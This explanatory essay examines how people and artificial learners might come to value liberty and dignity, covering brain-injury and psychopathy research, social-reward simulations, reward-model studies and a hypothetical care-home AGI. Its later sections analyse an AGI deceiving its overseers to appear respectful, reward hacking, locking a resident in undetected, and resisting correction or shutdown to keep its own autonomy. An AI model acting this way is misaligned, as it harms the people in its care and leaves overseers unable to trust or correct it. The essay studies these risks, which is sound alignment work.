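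In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old, one in a road accident and the other by a tumour. They had far less time to learn right from wrong before the damage than E.V.R., who had more than 30 years before his operation. Both grew up in stable homes and had normal intelligence, but they lied and stole, seemed to feel little guilt, and did not respond to punishment or to repeated attempts to help them.

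Unlike E.V.R., they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. They tended to judge what a person should do mainly by whether he would get into trouble, as young children often do. Adults seem able to keep their moral knowledge after it loses much of its influence on their choices, but children who lack that influence from the start may never acquire the knowledge properly.

This is the closest that brain injuries come to showing how ideals develop, and it fits the approval account fairly well. A child who is unmoved by other people's reactions has little reason to attend to what they are reacting to, so her world-model may be impaired as well as her wants. If so, Byrnes's separation between world-model and wants is cleaner in a mature brain than in a developing one, and a child who lacked Approval Reward might know much less about liberty than Nell's classmates do. But the two patients also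 failed to learn from other kinds of punishment, so we can't attribute their problems to insensitivity to approval in particular. Two cases are also very few, and a brain injured in infancy may develop abnormally in areas far from the original damage.

### Psychopathic offenders and moral dilemmas

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and impulsive behaviour. Byrnes attributes it partly to weak Approval Reward. If he is right, people with psychopathy should be able to learn what others admire without caring much about it.

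Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested the first half of that prediction in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. In some dilemmas, saving several people required harming someone through direct physical contact, such as by pushing him to his death. In others, the harm was caused less directly, such as by flipping a switch. All three groups judged direct harm less acceptable, and the psychopathic offenders' pattern of judgements did not differ from the others'. The researchers concluded that psychopathic offenders understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

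The dilemmas tested only the first part of that conclusion. The researchers inferred the second part from what is generally known about how psychopathic people behave, and did not measure how much these participants cared. Their groups were also small, so they could have missed a moderate difference in judgement. Koenigs and colleagues later reported that psychopathic prisoners with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to approve of direct harm.

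An offender may also give the expected answer because he knows what is expected. In the 1990s, James Blair found that psychopathic offenders were poor at distinguishing moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They tended to say that both would be wrong even if the rules allowed them, perhaps because they wanted to look reformed. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of those acts most people considered morally wrong, so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. This is good evidence that they know what other people think is wrong, but they may not be motivated by that knowledge, just as the lawyer's colleague may know what other people admire without being moved by it.

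Psychopathy can't show what would happen to a person who lacked only a reward for approval. People with the disorder often differ from others in fear, sympathy and self-control too, and many have had violent childhoods or used drugs heavily. Researchers can't assign psychopathy at random, and most people with it, unlike E.V.R., can't be compared with how they were before the disorder. Many also seem to enjoy admiration, though Byrnes could attribute some of that to a separate drive he proposes to have others fear and defer to us.

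### Whether moral belief can lack motivation

Philosophers have used these patients to argue about whether a person can sincerely believe that something is right without being at all motivated to do it. *Motive internalism* is the view that this is impossible. According to internalists, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to keep a promise must be at least slightly motivated to keep it, though other motives may be stronger.

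Adina Roskies argued in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) that patients like E.V.R. prove internalists wrong. These patients use moral words correctly, reason well about moral problems and learned their moral concepts in the usual way before they were injured, so there is no good reason to deny that they have moral beliefs. Yet they often fail to act on them. Roskies also cited a study in which such patients, unlike healthy people, sweated almost no more than usual when they looked at disturbing pictures, although they responded normally to a loud noise. She took this as evidence that they lacked the motivation to act on their moral beliefs.

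Internalists could make the weaker claim that moral beliefs motivate anyone who is practically rational. Roskies answered that this claim is nearly trivial if being practically rational just means being motivated by one's moral beliefs. If it means something else, internalists have to show why moral beliefs would always motivate such a person.

In *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008), Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that the relevant beliefs are those people form about their own conduct at the time, such as "I ought to pay this man back today". E.V.R.'s tests were about hypothetical problems, and nobody had shown that he made such a judgement about himself and then felt no inclination to act on it. His life after the operation also looks more like a series of terrible decisions than like indifference to morality. Kennett and Fine doubted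 that psychopaths and people injured in infancy understood moral concepts well enough to be counterexamples.

The results Cima and colleagues published two years later weaken that last point, but they too concern hypothetical cases. The study of skin responses also gives Roskies less support than it seems to. The responses returned when the researchers asked patients to describe and comment on the pictures, so the patients may feel something when they make a judgement but make one only when asked. Sweating is also a measure of arousal, and a person can be motivated to return a book without being aroused enough to sweat.

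Byrnes's account of the smoker who says he is going to quit suggests another reason for caution. When E.V.R. answered Saver and Damasio's questions, he was choosing what to say, and he may have been as sincere as the smoker. Later, when he was choosing what to do, the right answer may never have come to mind, in which case Kennett and Fine would be right that he made no moral judgement at that moment. Or it may have come to mind but motivated him too weakly to determine his choice. He would then still have had some motivation, which is all that internalists require.

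Researchers could test this more directly by overpaying a patient for taking part in a study, in a way that seemed accidental and untraceable. They would first ask him, as casually as possible, whether he thought he ought to return the extra money, then see whether he did. They would also give him an equally easy chance to do something purely for his own benefit, such as collecting a refund. If he collected the refund but kept the overpayment, while sincerely saying that he ought to return it, Roskies would have a much better case. If he did neither, the result would be better evidence of his trouble with decisions than of a lack of moral motivation.

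## Experiments with artificial learners

An engineer can add or remove a single source of reward in an artificial learner without changing anything else, then see what the learner does when nobody rewards it any more. Brain injury and psychopathy, by contrast, change many things about a person at once.

### A learner whose caregiver leaves

In 2024, researchers used simulations to study *value internalization*, the process by which children keep doing what their parents taught them after the parents have gone. Their learner, or *agent*, acts in a simulated world while a caregiver rewards it for behaving as she would like. Then she leaves, and the agent has to carry on without her. Put simply, its reward at any moment is

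reward = what the world gives + what the caregiver gives

and the second term disappears when she does.

When its teacher stops praising a behaviour, an ordinary reinforcement learner unlearns it. The learner keeps updating its value estimates, and because the behaviour no longer brings reward, its estimated value falls through extinction.

The caregiver's feedback rewards the researchers' alternative agent and also trains an *internal social reward* model to predict her reactions. Once she has gone, the model's prediction replaces her reward. In the simulations, this stopped agents from unlearning the behaviour.

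The rule that gave "liberty" its value also shows how the two agents differ. Suppose the caregiver gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent tidies a room, the value estimate and the internal model both learn at a rate of 0.1, and the caregiver leaves after 20 lessons. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the simulations.

| Value of tidying | When she leaves | After tidying 10 more times | After tidying 50 more times |
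|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0.88 | 0.31 | Almost 0 |
| Agent with an internal model | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The second row assumes that the internal model stops learning when the caregiver leaves. If her absence counted as a score of zero, the model would unlearn her preferences, as the ordinary agent does. How long the lawyer's love of liberty lasts depends on the same distinction between a score of zero and no score.

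The design is close to Byrnes's account of how the waiter gets a real reward from imagined approval. The simulations show that a learner built this way can keep its values, but they can't show that the brain works the same way.

An internal model can also help in places the caregiver never saw. A memorised route is no use in a new building, but an agent with a model that recognises what the caregiver liked can reward itself for finding it by any route, and so learn a new one. In experiments, agents with an internal model could generalise to tasks unlike those they had trained on, though there were limits, especially when the new tasks were more demanding.

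Agents that had too few lessons sometimes found things that their internal model scored highly but that the caregiver had not been trying to teach. Engineers call this *reward hacking*. Suppose the caregiver leaves after only five lessons, when the model scores a tidy room at 0.41. If the model happens to give 0.5 to standing in a corner, where the agent never stood during the lessons, the agent will get a higher score by standing there than by tidying. Had the caregiver stayed, she would have corrected this the first time she saw it. Similarly, a student whose inspiring teacher left after a week might conclude that the point of liberty was to make speeches about it.

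The agents internalised rewards for helping others as well as for reaching their own goals. Helping can take time that an agent could spend on itself, so it comes closer to meeting the sacrifice test than tidying a room does. How much an agent would give up depends on the size of its internal reward. An agent with an internal reward of 0.88 should refuse a bribe of 0.8 but accept a bribe of 1.

The agent receives the caregiver's praise as a number that is automatically rewarding, whereas people have to work out what praise means. This simplification matters a good deal for ideals. An agent that did not interpret the rewards from Ho and colleagues' dog trainers would presumably keep walking in circles after its owner had left.

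### Later work on learning from social reward

Several later projects relax other assumptions. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulated agents that learn from others without working out what those others want. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the values of two rewarded places after training. Nearly all the agents did worse at first, and social learning had given some of them inflated values that could now mislead them. But most of the social learners eventually estimated the values more accurately than agents that had learned alone.

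That is useful when a learner should adapt, but an ideal sometimes has to persist even after the rewards change. If the lawyer's town stops rewarding people for defending free speech and starts rewarding them for keeping quiet, an agent that quickly learns the new values fails the persistence test.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if people never stop rewarding a learner, its behaviour in each situation converges to the frequency with which they reward that behaviour there. The learner eventually does what people always reward every time, what they reward seven times in ten seven times in ten, and what they never reward not at all. In the worked example, its expected shortfall after t generations is about 102/t, or roughly 0.005 after 20,000 generations. The shortfall shrinks much more slowly at the start, because most situations have not yet come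 up.

A learner like this would reproduce the attitudes of its town. If the town were evenly divided over whether to protect offensive speakers, the learner would protect them half the time. The printer who went to prison for his pamphlets, by contrast, held to liberty when most of the rewards were for abandoning it.

The people who give the rewards may also be unreliable. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a learner with many evaluators, some of whom reward whatever agrees with its existing preferences. The proposed remedy is a second, much rarer signal, which the learner uses only to check which evaluators to trust. Without some such check, an internal reward model trained by those evaluators would keep rewarding the learner for following its existing preferences, even after the evaluators had left.

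### Agents that learn what their group punishes

Most people learn about liberty from a whole community, whose members are learning from one another at the same time. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) simulated such a community.

In one of the two games, 16 agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so a field of one colour should produce about three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. All the agents gain if they settle on one colour, but the two halves prefer different colours, and each agent would rather eat than plant.

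The agents can also zap each other with a beam. One zap freezes the victim for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 of its points and removes it from the game for a while.

Every agent learns of every zap and of every time an agent could have zapped another but didn't. It uses these records to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts things into categories, to predict whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. In the berry game, an agent gets a bonus of 0.2 for zapping another that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses 0.4 for zapping any other agent.

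Vinitsky and colleagues built in a reward for eating, a penalty for being zapped and a bonus for punishing as the group does. They left the agents to learn what the group disapproves of, what to plant and when to zap. The reward function doesn't itself penalize planting blue or reward agents for doing a share of the planting. This split between what is built in and what is learned resembles Sripada and Stich's innate norm system. It resembles Approval Reward less, because an agent gets its bonus for agreeing with the group about whom to punish, and would get it even if every other agent disapproved of that agent.

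The researchers ran the berry game 20 times with the bonus and compared the results with those of ordinary agents. With the bonus, the leading colour came to cover more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more, even after subtracting what they lost from being zapped. They did not zap noticeably more often than the ordinary agents, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps. Agents in the second game, who had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, also did better with the bonus.

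This comparison comes closest so far to raising Nell, the girl with no innate interest in approval, alongside her classmates. The two kinds of agent differ only in one social drive and the mechanisms that support it, and groups without that drive cooperate less. But the game tests whether a group develops a norm, and Nell's town already has one.

The berry experiment also bears on a reader's objection, in the comments on *Social drives 2*, that Approval Reward could sustain punishment but not start it. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary clashes of interest, and something similar seems to happen in the experiment. Agents have a selfish reason to zap rivals who might eat a berry first, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earliest pattern the classifiers detect is about that simple. The bonus then leads each agent to punish in line with the pattern, which strengthens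 it. A built-in reward for agreeing with the group can therefore turn accidental punishments into a norm, at least in a simple world.

The norm need not be a good one. If the agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and zap those who don't plant, the group can settle on blue even though no agent prefers it. The group should still collect more points than it would from an evenly mixed field, because many more berries grow. But an agent that replanted in red would be more likely to get zapped, even if everyone might be better off with red. The same mechanism could presumably have led Nell's town to revere censorship.

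How an agent would do on the three tests depends on whether it is obeying the norm or enforcing it. Agents obey largely to avoid zaps, so an agent that could safely eat without planting would have little reason to plant. An agent's bonus for enforcing the norm comes from its own classifier, which the researchers freeze partway through training, so it would keep earning the bonus even if the other agents had stopped caring about the norm.

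An agent's commitment to punishing fairly can be outweighed, though, by a reward larger than the penalty for punishing unfairly. In the pollution game, an apple is worth 1 point and zapping somebody against the classifier's advice normally carries a 2-point penalty. When the researchers lowered the penalty to 0.9, an agent could come out ahead by zapping someone unfairly to get a single apple. The groups earned slightly less than before, but still more than groups of ordinary agents. By contrast, some of the people in Berns and colleagues' auction refused to name any price.

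Freezing the classifier was essential. When the researchers let it keep learning, the group's earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. They are not sure why, but one possibility is that once a norm succeeds and nobody misbehaves, the classifier gets no new examples of punishment and forgets what the group used to punish. Human communities may avoid this partly by telling stories, as Nell's school does every year about the printer.

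### Which words reward models score highest

Liberty is much more abstract than the colour of berries. Language models at least use the word "liberty", and their training depends directly on people's approval. Engineers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model serves as the reward function during this training, though it has itself learned from examples.

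In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten of these reward models score every possible single-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and fragments of words from which language models build text. Models based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 of them, and those based on Google's Gemma have about 256,000.

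In one Llama-based model, "freedom" scored highest at 3.36. Two capitalised versions of the word came next, followed by "LOVE" at 3.25 and "LIFE" at 3.20. The words "opportunity" and "discovery" were also near the top. In a Gemma-based model from the same developer, words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope" ranked highly instead. The main results contain no comparable finding for "autonomy" or "dignity".

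The lead that "freedom" has over "LOVE" is tiny. Reward models of this kind usually turn a difference in scores into a prediction about which answer people would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

With a score difference of 0.11, the model in effect predicts that people would choose "freedom" over "LOVE" about 53% of the time. The lowest scores are below −11, so the model separates both words from the lowest-scoring items far more clearly than from each other.

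More troublingly, the model that scored "freedom" highest gave "homosexuals" nearly the lowest score of any token. Christian and colleagues think such scores come from training data in which the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in answers that people rejected as unsafe. Whatever the cause, the high score for "freedom" did not come with a high score for a group whose freedom has often been in danger.

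The researchers also compared the scores with more than 1.8 million choices website visitors had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings correlated only moderately with the visitors' choices, with an average rank correlation of 0.29. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first, which is hard to interpret as a considered judgement. Most of the models also gave higher scores to common words than to rare ones, so "freedom" may score highly partly because people write it often.

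### Where the preference for freedom comes from

The difference between the two models was general. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question. They used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual goals, with words like "freedom" and "success") and *communion* (relationships, with words like "love" and "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

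On average, the ten best answers from the Llama-based models included 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, so the results don't mean that these models prioritized freedom above all else. The ten best answers from the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it further on people's preferences. The researchers traced the difference back to those original models. Llama was already more likely than Gemma to answer with agency words before any training on preferences. They also measured how far each model favoured a given answer, and in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models, the result leaned more towards Llama for "Freedom" than for "Love".

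They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preferences. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early but never closed. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. A pair of models that other researchers had trained slightly differently still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

Much of these models' leaning towards freedom therefore came from predicting text, not from anyone's approval. This is a slight problem for a strict division between beliefs and wants. What Llama learned about how people write about freedom seems like part of a world-model, yet it later affected the scores Llama gave as a reward model. That fits Carruthers's view that beliefs can create value. But the overlap is probably due in large part to how engineers build reward models, by converting a network that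 predicts words into one that scores them. There is no particular reason to think the brain makes its value estimator that way.

### Why a high score is not yet a goal

A reward model scores answers, and the language model that people talk to is a separate system. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for how the first shapes the second:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × e^(β × score)

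Here β sets how strongly the scores count, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The trained model's answers therefore depend on both the scores and how it tended to answer before this training.

The reward model scores "freedom" at 3.36 and "LOVE" at 3.25. If the language model was originally three times as likely to answer "LOVE" as "freedom", it will still be about 2.7 times as likely to do so after training with a β of 1. With a β of 10, the two answers become about equally likely. The starting odds and the values of β are invented, but they show that the highest-scoring word need not be the trained model's most likely answer. Christian and colleagues say it remains unclear how their findings carry over to the trained models.

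Even a model that answered "freedom" every time would only have learned what to say when someone asks about the greatest thing ever. A goal has to affect the choice of plans, including plans that nobody describes with that word. If the model were helping a landlord draft rules for tenants, for example, a goal of protecting freedom should make it reluctant to forbid visitors, and the word's score does not measure that reluctance.

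Byrnes's example of the smoker shows the same gap between what people say and what they do. A reward model's score for a single word is even weaker evidence of conduct, because it rates only the use of the word and involves no choice between freedom and any other goal.

### Attempts to simulate Byrnes's social drives

The direct test would be to give Approval Reward to an artificial learner and see whether it comes to value an ideal. Nobody appears to have published such a simulation in 2025 or 2026. At the end of 2025, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* that he didn't yet know what would happen if an AGI had something like human social instincts. His plans for 2026 still included writing rough code for suitable reward functions.

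In *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"* (2022), a group of volunteers in Hamburg announced that they had built a toy world and a simple agent based on Byrnes's framework, and had listed more than 60 candidate instincts. They hoped to show that a few instincts are enough to produce prosocial behaviour. A later *aintelope project update* describes slow but steady progress by volunteers, most of whom had full-time jobs.

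Other researchers have simulated drives that resemble parts of Byrnes's account. In *Learning to Make Friends* (2025), language-model agents on a simulated social network receive rewards for posting, for positive feedback and for supportive replies. The reward for positive feedback is a simple reward for approval, but it depends on feedback the agents actually receive, whereas Byrnes's version also responds to imagined approval.

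Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, gave simulated agents a drive to understand others and be understood by them. Rewards for imitating another agent, influencing it and being influenced by it, and anticipating its moves made agents prefer social interaction, while curiosity alone did not. These rewards also helped agents cooperate when only one of them stood to gain. This supports the idea that a learner may need some specifically social reward before it takes much interest in others. It is also some evidence that Nell's curiosity would not be enough to interest her in other people, although her dependence on her parents for food and comfort might be.

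Two more projects model something closer to sympathy than to approval. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) links the bodily states of simulated agents, so that one agent's hunger can matter to another. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), an agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses those predictions to estimate what it would have earned in the place of others it observes. Byrnes thinks people understand others' emotions in much the same way. One weakness of the method is that an agent that spends all its time cleaning may stop receiving rewards for apples, and so lose its ability to judge what apples are worth to others. The researchers address this by having agents replay past rewarding experiences.

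None of these agents combines the three features that matter for the waiter: guessing what another agent feels about it, caring more about that guess if the other agent seems important and friendly, and getting a real reward from imagining that agent after they have parted.

### From berries and words to dignity

Adding those parts would still not explain how an agent could recognise an abstract ideal. In the berry game, an agent changes colour to match whatever it last planted, so others can see what it has been doing. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs a visible cue of this kind. An agent in a navigation task can likewise recognise its goal when it reaches it. Dignity has no such cue. A camera might record nearly the same movements when someone crawls across a restaurant floor for money, which is undignified, as when someone does so to find a child's lost earring,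 which is not.

Modern language models can explain that difference easily, so artificial learners no longer lack the concept. The simulated agents have values that demonstrably guide what they do, but those values attach to simple things. The word scores don't show whether any of the language models' rich concepts guides what the models do. An experiment on ideals would need an agent that understands dignity and has learned what to value from the approval of others.

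Researchers could raise two such agents among others that admire dignity, one with Approval Reward and one without it, and make sure that both could explain the ideal equally well. Later they would move each agent to a place where nobody cared about dignity and nobody could see what the agent did. There they would offer it something it wanted in return for humiliating a stranger in a way its teachers had never mentioned. If both agents refused, or neither did, Approval Reward would have made no difference. If only the agent with Approval Reward refused, the researchers could raise the offer to find out how much it would turn down, and repeat the test months later to see whether that amount had changed.

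## Whether a brain-like AGI would come to value liberty and dignity

Suppose a brain-like AGI runs a small care home. One resident, Ruth, is 84 and likes to walk by the river alone before breakfast. She has fallen twice and knows she may fall again. The AGI controls the doors and gets a reward for keeping injuries down. It could lock Ruth's door every morning without any inspector finding out. It has read as much about liberty and dignity as any philosopher, so it can explain why locking her in would be wrong. Would it leave the door unlocked?

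Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so any answer is a prediction. The table gives predictions for four designs. Byrnes has written about how social rewards might affect an AGI, focusing mostly on honesty and kindness, but he does not work out what they would mean for liberty.

| Design | Predicted attitude to Ruth's liberty | What comes from Byrnes | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Belief without motivational pull, or instrumental value where respecting liberty is useful | An AGI without social rewards would be indifferent to people | The indifference extends to liberty |
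| Approval of chosen people | Mostly instrumental value, perhaps terminal value through pride | Approval tends to teach the appearance of a trait | Liberty works like honesty |
| Approval and sympathy | Terminal value for her happiness, mostly instrumental value for her liberty | Strong sympathy would override people's choices | How the balance would work out for liberty |
| Approval, sympathy and a liking for autonomy | Terminal value for the AGI's own autonomy, perhaps for hers | A liking can grow into pride | The whole application to autonomy |

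### An AGI that has only read about liberty

The first AGI is curious and wants to prevent injuries, but it has no social rewards. On Byrnes's account, it would learn an excellent world-model of liberty from its reading, but its value estimator would barely change, so it would lock the door. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes that the first brain-like AGIs that people build will be like this, pursuing their rewards with "callous indifference to human welfare or norm-following" and lying whenever it helps.

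This AGI might still respect liberty for instrumental reasons. If Ruth's daughter visited every morning and could have the AGI replaced, it would leave Ruth's door unlocked until the visits stopped. It would also want freedom for itself, because almost any goal is easier to reach without interference. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because the same means are useful for many different goals. So the AGI could resist losing control of the doors and still be willing to lock Ruth in.

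Other theories give slightly more reason for hope. Carruthers would expect the belief that liberty is good to motivate an AGI somewhat, if machines form beliefs as people do. An AGI that depended on people for repairs might also learn to value their approval, much as a baby might learn to value approval because it comes with food and warmth. But either motive would have to outweigh a built-in reward for preventing injuries, and the desire for approval would probably fade once the AGI could look after itself.

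### An AGI that wants approval

The second AGI also has Approval Reward. Byrnes points out that its makers could choose whom it admires, whereas parents can't stop their teenagers from idolising terrible people. Ordinary software for recognising people on video could identify those whose opinions should affect the AGI's reward. Suppose the makers choose a panel of five people who care deeply about the liberty of old people and discuss the AGI's work with it every week.

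Without an innate liking for autonomy, the AGI can't start by enjoying freedom and then become proud of it, which rules out the desire-first route. It has to learn the ideal person-first, from the panel. Byrnes thinks this gives engineers control over whose approval the AGI wants but little control over how it gets that approval. He imagines an overseer called Hugh. Some of the things Hugh approves of may involve honesty or integrity and others may not, but in every case Hugh expresses approval, so the AGI would tend to learn how to come across well to him. It might never become the kind of AGI he would approve of if he knew everything. Byrnes expects it to end up with something like an ordinary drive for status, and to lie, cheat and steal for approval.

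Respect for liberty may be even easier to fake than honesty. A lie can leave a false statement that somebody could check. But if Ruth stays indoors, the panel will see nothing wrong unless it knows that she wanted to go out, and the AGI can report that she now prefers quiet mornings. People also value many freedoms that they rarely use, so it may be years before anyone notices that one is gone.

The learning rule for several cues shows how an AGI could come to value seeming to respect liberty more than actually respecting it. Suppose the AGI has a separate concept for each, both with a starting value of 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Its lessons alternate between leaving Ruth free while the panel watches, when both concepts are present, and only giving a convincing impression of having done so. Actual respect earns approval worth 1. Pretence also earns 1 if the panel believes it, and 0 if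 the panel does not. These figures are illustrative.

| | Seeming, after 20 lessons | Really respecting, after 20 lessons | Seeming, after 100 lessons | Really respecting, after 100 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel always fooled | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Panel never fooled | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.91 |

With the gullible panel, the value of real respect peaks at about 0.30 after 15 lessons and then fades, because the appearance of respect alone predicts approval perfectly. Further training then makes the AGI worse, whereas it makes the AGI better when the panel is perceptive. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest where overseers can't tell real respect from its appearance, which is likely to happen more often as the AGI becomes cleverer than they are.

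For a human comparison, a reader who commented on *Social drives 2* describes herself as having almost no empathic concern or guilt but a very strong wish for people to like her. She says she has learned to act kindly fairly reliably while feeling little for others, which is roughly what one would expect from approval without sympathy. But this is only one person's self-description, and she also has trouble noticing her own emotions. Byrnes guesses that she may feel guilt without recognising it.

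### Whether pride or early training could help

One reply to Byrnes's argument is that pride can work without an audience. An imagined panel is harder to fool than a real one, because the AGI imagining it knows what really happened. Byrnes similarly notes that a person's own reward function has access to their thoughts, while their friends don't. If the AGI pictures the panel discovering Ruth behind a locked door, it gets a real punishment, even if the panel will never discover her. It would then care about being an AGI that respects liberty, which is close to a terminal value.

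However, the AGI has some choice about what to imagine. It might instead imagine the panel reading its reassuring report, and that thought would be more attractive if it had pretended successfully before. Another reader doubts that pride is as independent of approval as it feels, and suggests that Byrnes's confidence when he disagrees with people in public may include a faint expectation that everyone will eventually agree with him.

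Another reply is that programmers could lock in good habits before bad ones develop. A young AGI may be too inept to deceive anyone, so it might win approval only by really respecting liberty. After 20 such lessons, seeming to respect liberty and really respecting it would each have a value of about 0.49. If the programmers then stopped these values from changing, the AGI would keep some real regard for liberty even after it learned to deceive.

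Byrnes doubts that the good habits would come first, because a learner that predicts people's reactions soon discovers how to seem honest. He also wonders whether programmers could find the right concept inside the AGI and attach value to it directly, but doesn't yet know how that would work. Despite his doubts about approval, he would still design the AGI to want some approval from real people, partly because this can encourage respect for democratic fairness.

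Dignity may be easier to teach than liberty. An AGI with Approval Reward innately dislikes something close to humiliation, because contempt from people it admires is punishing. It might therefore come to admire people who never treat others with contempt, and take pride in being like them. This would be a desire-first route to dignity, though Byrnes doesn't propose it, and it covers only the part of dignity that concerns how others see you. It might stop the AGI from mocking Ruth to her face, but not from discussing her bladder in front of visitors when she is too confused to mind.

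### An AGI that also feels sympathy

The third AGI also has Sympathy Reward, so it wants the people it sees as friends to be happy. Ruth hates being shut in and comes back from the river cheerful, so the AGI has a reason to unlock the door that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. But it values her happiness for its own sake, and her liberty mainly because people tend to be miserable without it. If a drug could make Ruth equally content in her armchair, the AGI would have little reason to prefer the walk. Making it especially sensitive to people's frustration at confinement wouldn't solve the problem, because the drug could remove that frustration too.

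Byrnes thinks an AGI driven by sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because in people it leads to pride in respecting what others want. He tests whether that pride would hold by having an imagined pessimist and optimist argue about it.

The pessimist thinks sympathy would gradually win out over pride in following norms, because sympathy is directed at a definite outcome, while what counts as following norms changes with the norms. An AGI that would never drug Ruth against her will might slowly and unintentionally make society more comfortable with sedation, until drugging her no longer broke any norm. Human culture has often changed this way, as people followed local incentives with little forethought.

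The optimist replies that the pessimist is treating the proud side of the AGI as stupid. An AGI that cares about norms could notice that its own conduct was shifting people's judgement, and object to that as well. A single AGI that plans ahead is also different from a culture that nobody directs. And people have both motives, yet normal people wouldn't force anyone into a machine that simulates a pleasant life. The pessimist answers that humanity may eventually do that too.

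The optimist also argues that there should be a strength of sympathy that does good without taking over, since sympathy that is too weak does nothing and sympathy that is too strong overrides everything else. The pessimist mostly accepts this but points out that nobody knows what that strength is.

The balance between the AGI's pride and its sympathy may also change over time. Suppose the AGI's pride in respecting Ruth's choice is worth 1, and sedating her would raise her happiness by H, which the AGI multiplies by the strength of its sympathy, s. It will sedate her if s × H is more than 1. If s is 0.05, a drug with an H of 10 is worth only 0.5 to the AGI, so it won't sedate her. A later drug with an H of 100 would be worth 5, so it would. A setting that works today could therefore fail as technology improves, unless the AGI's sympathy levels off at high levels of happiness or its pride grows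 with what is at stake.

### An AGI that likes autonomy

The fourth AGI also has an innate liking for autonomy. Its programmers couldn't attach this liking to the concept of liberty, but they could reward something cruder, such as having many actions available or carrying out a plan without interference. This might work like a gosling's crude detector of mother-like things. The AGI would enjoy acting freely and could come to admire people who are enthusiastic about freedom. Approval Reward might then make it proud to support freedom.

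Byrnes's own example of this process is his pride in being honest and clear, which he thinks grew out of an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. As he notes, any goal-seeking agent will want to avoid confusion anyway, so the innate drive is useful for safety only because it can lead to that pride. The same is true of autonomy, since even the first AGI wants freedom of action but has no reason to find other people's love of freedom exciting.

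It is doubtful that an AGI that loves its own freedom would therefore protect other people's. A proud wine connoisseur needn't care whether anyone else has wine, and many slaveholders were passionate about their own liberty. We can therefore be much more confident that the AGI would have a terminal value for its own autonomy than for other people's. Valuing its own autonomy would be dangerous because it would give the AGI an additional reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off.

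There may be safer, indirect ways for an AGI to come to value liberty. Byrnes suggests that people learn from experience that it is good to be around those who are compassionate towards them, and that this eventually leads them to take pride in being compassionate. Similarly, an AGI without an innate liking for autonomy might find that it gets more done with people who let it work in its own way. It might come to admire them for this and take pride in treating others the same way.

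Curiosity might also lead an AGI to value at least free speech, because an AGI that loves finding things out has reason to dislike censorship and to admire people who defied it. Byrnes's preferred plan is to build something like a truth-seeking, disagreeable nerd, which would work out humanity's options for dealing with dangerous AI and explain them frankly. He also says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the others he can think of seem worse. Such an AGI might well defend the printer who published banned pamphlets, but it is less likely to care about Ruth's walks.

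### Whose liberty the ideal would cover

An AGI could value liberty and still not care whether people have it. Byrnes thinks people's innate detectors for other people reliably make them care about family members and reliably fail to make them care about bacteria, with creatures such as flies in between. If an AGI cares about too few kinds of things, it may care no more about people than most people do about bacteria. If it cares about too many, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears that could have gone to people.

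The circle of concern can also change. Byrnes describes people who see bees as automatons until their friends start to care about bees. The circle can shrink too, because sympathizing with someone who is suffering is unpleasant. An AGI might find it more comfortable to stop thinking about its most distressed residents, and so stop caring whether their doors are locked.

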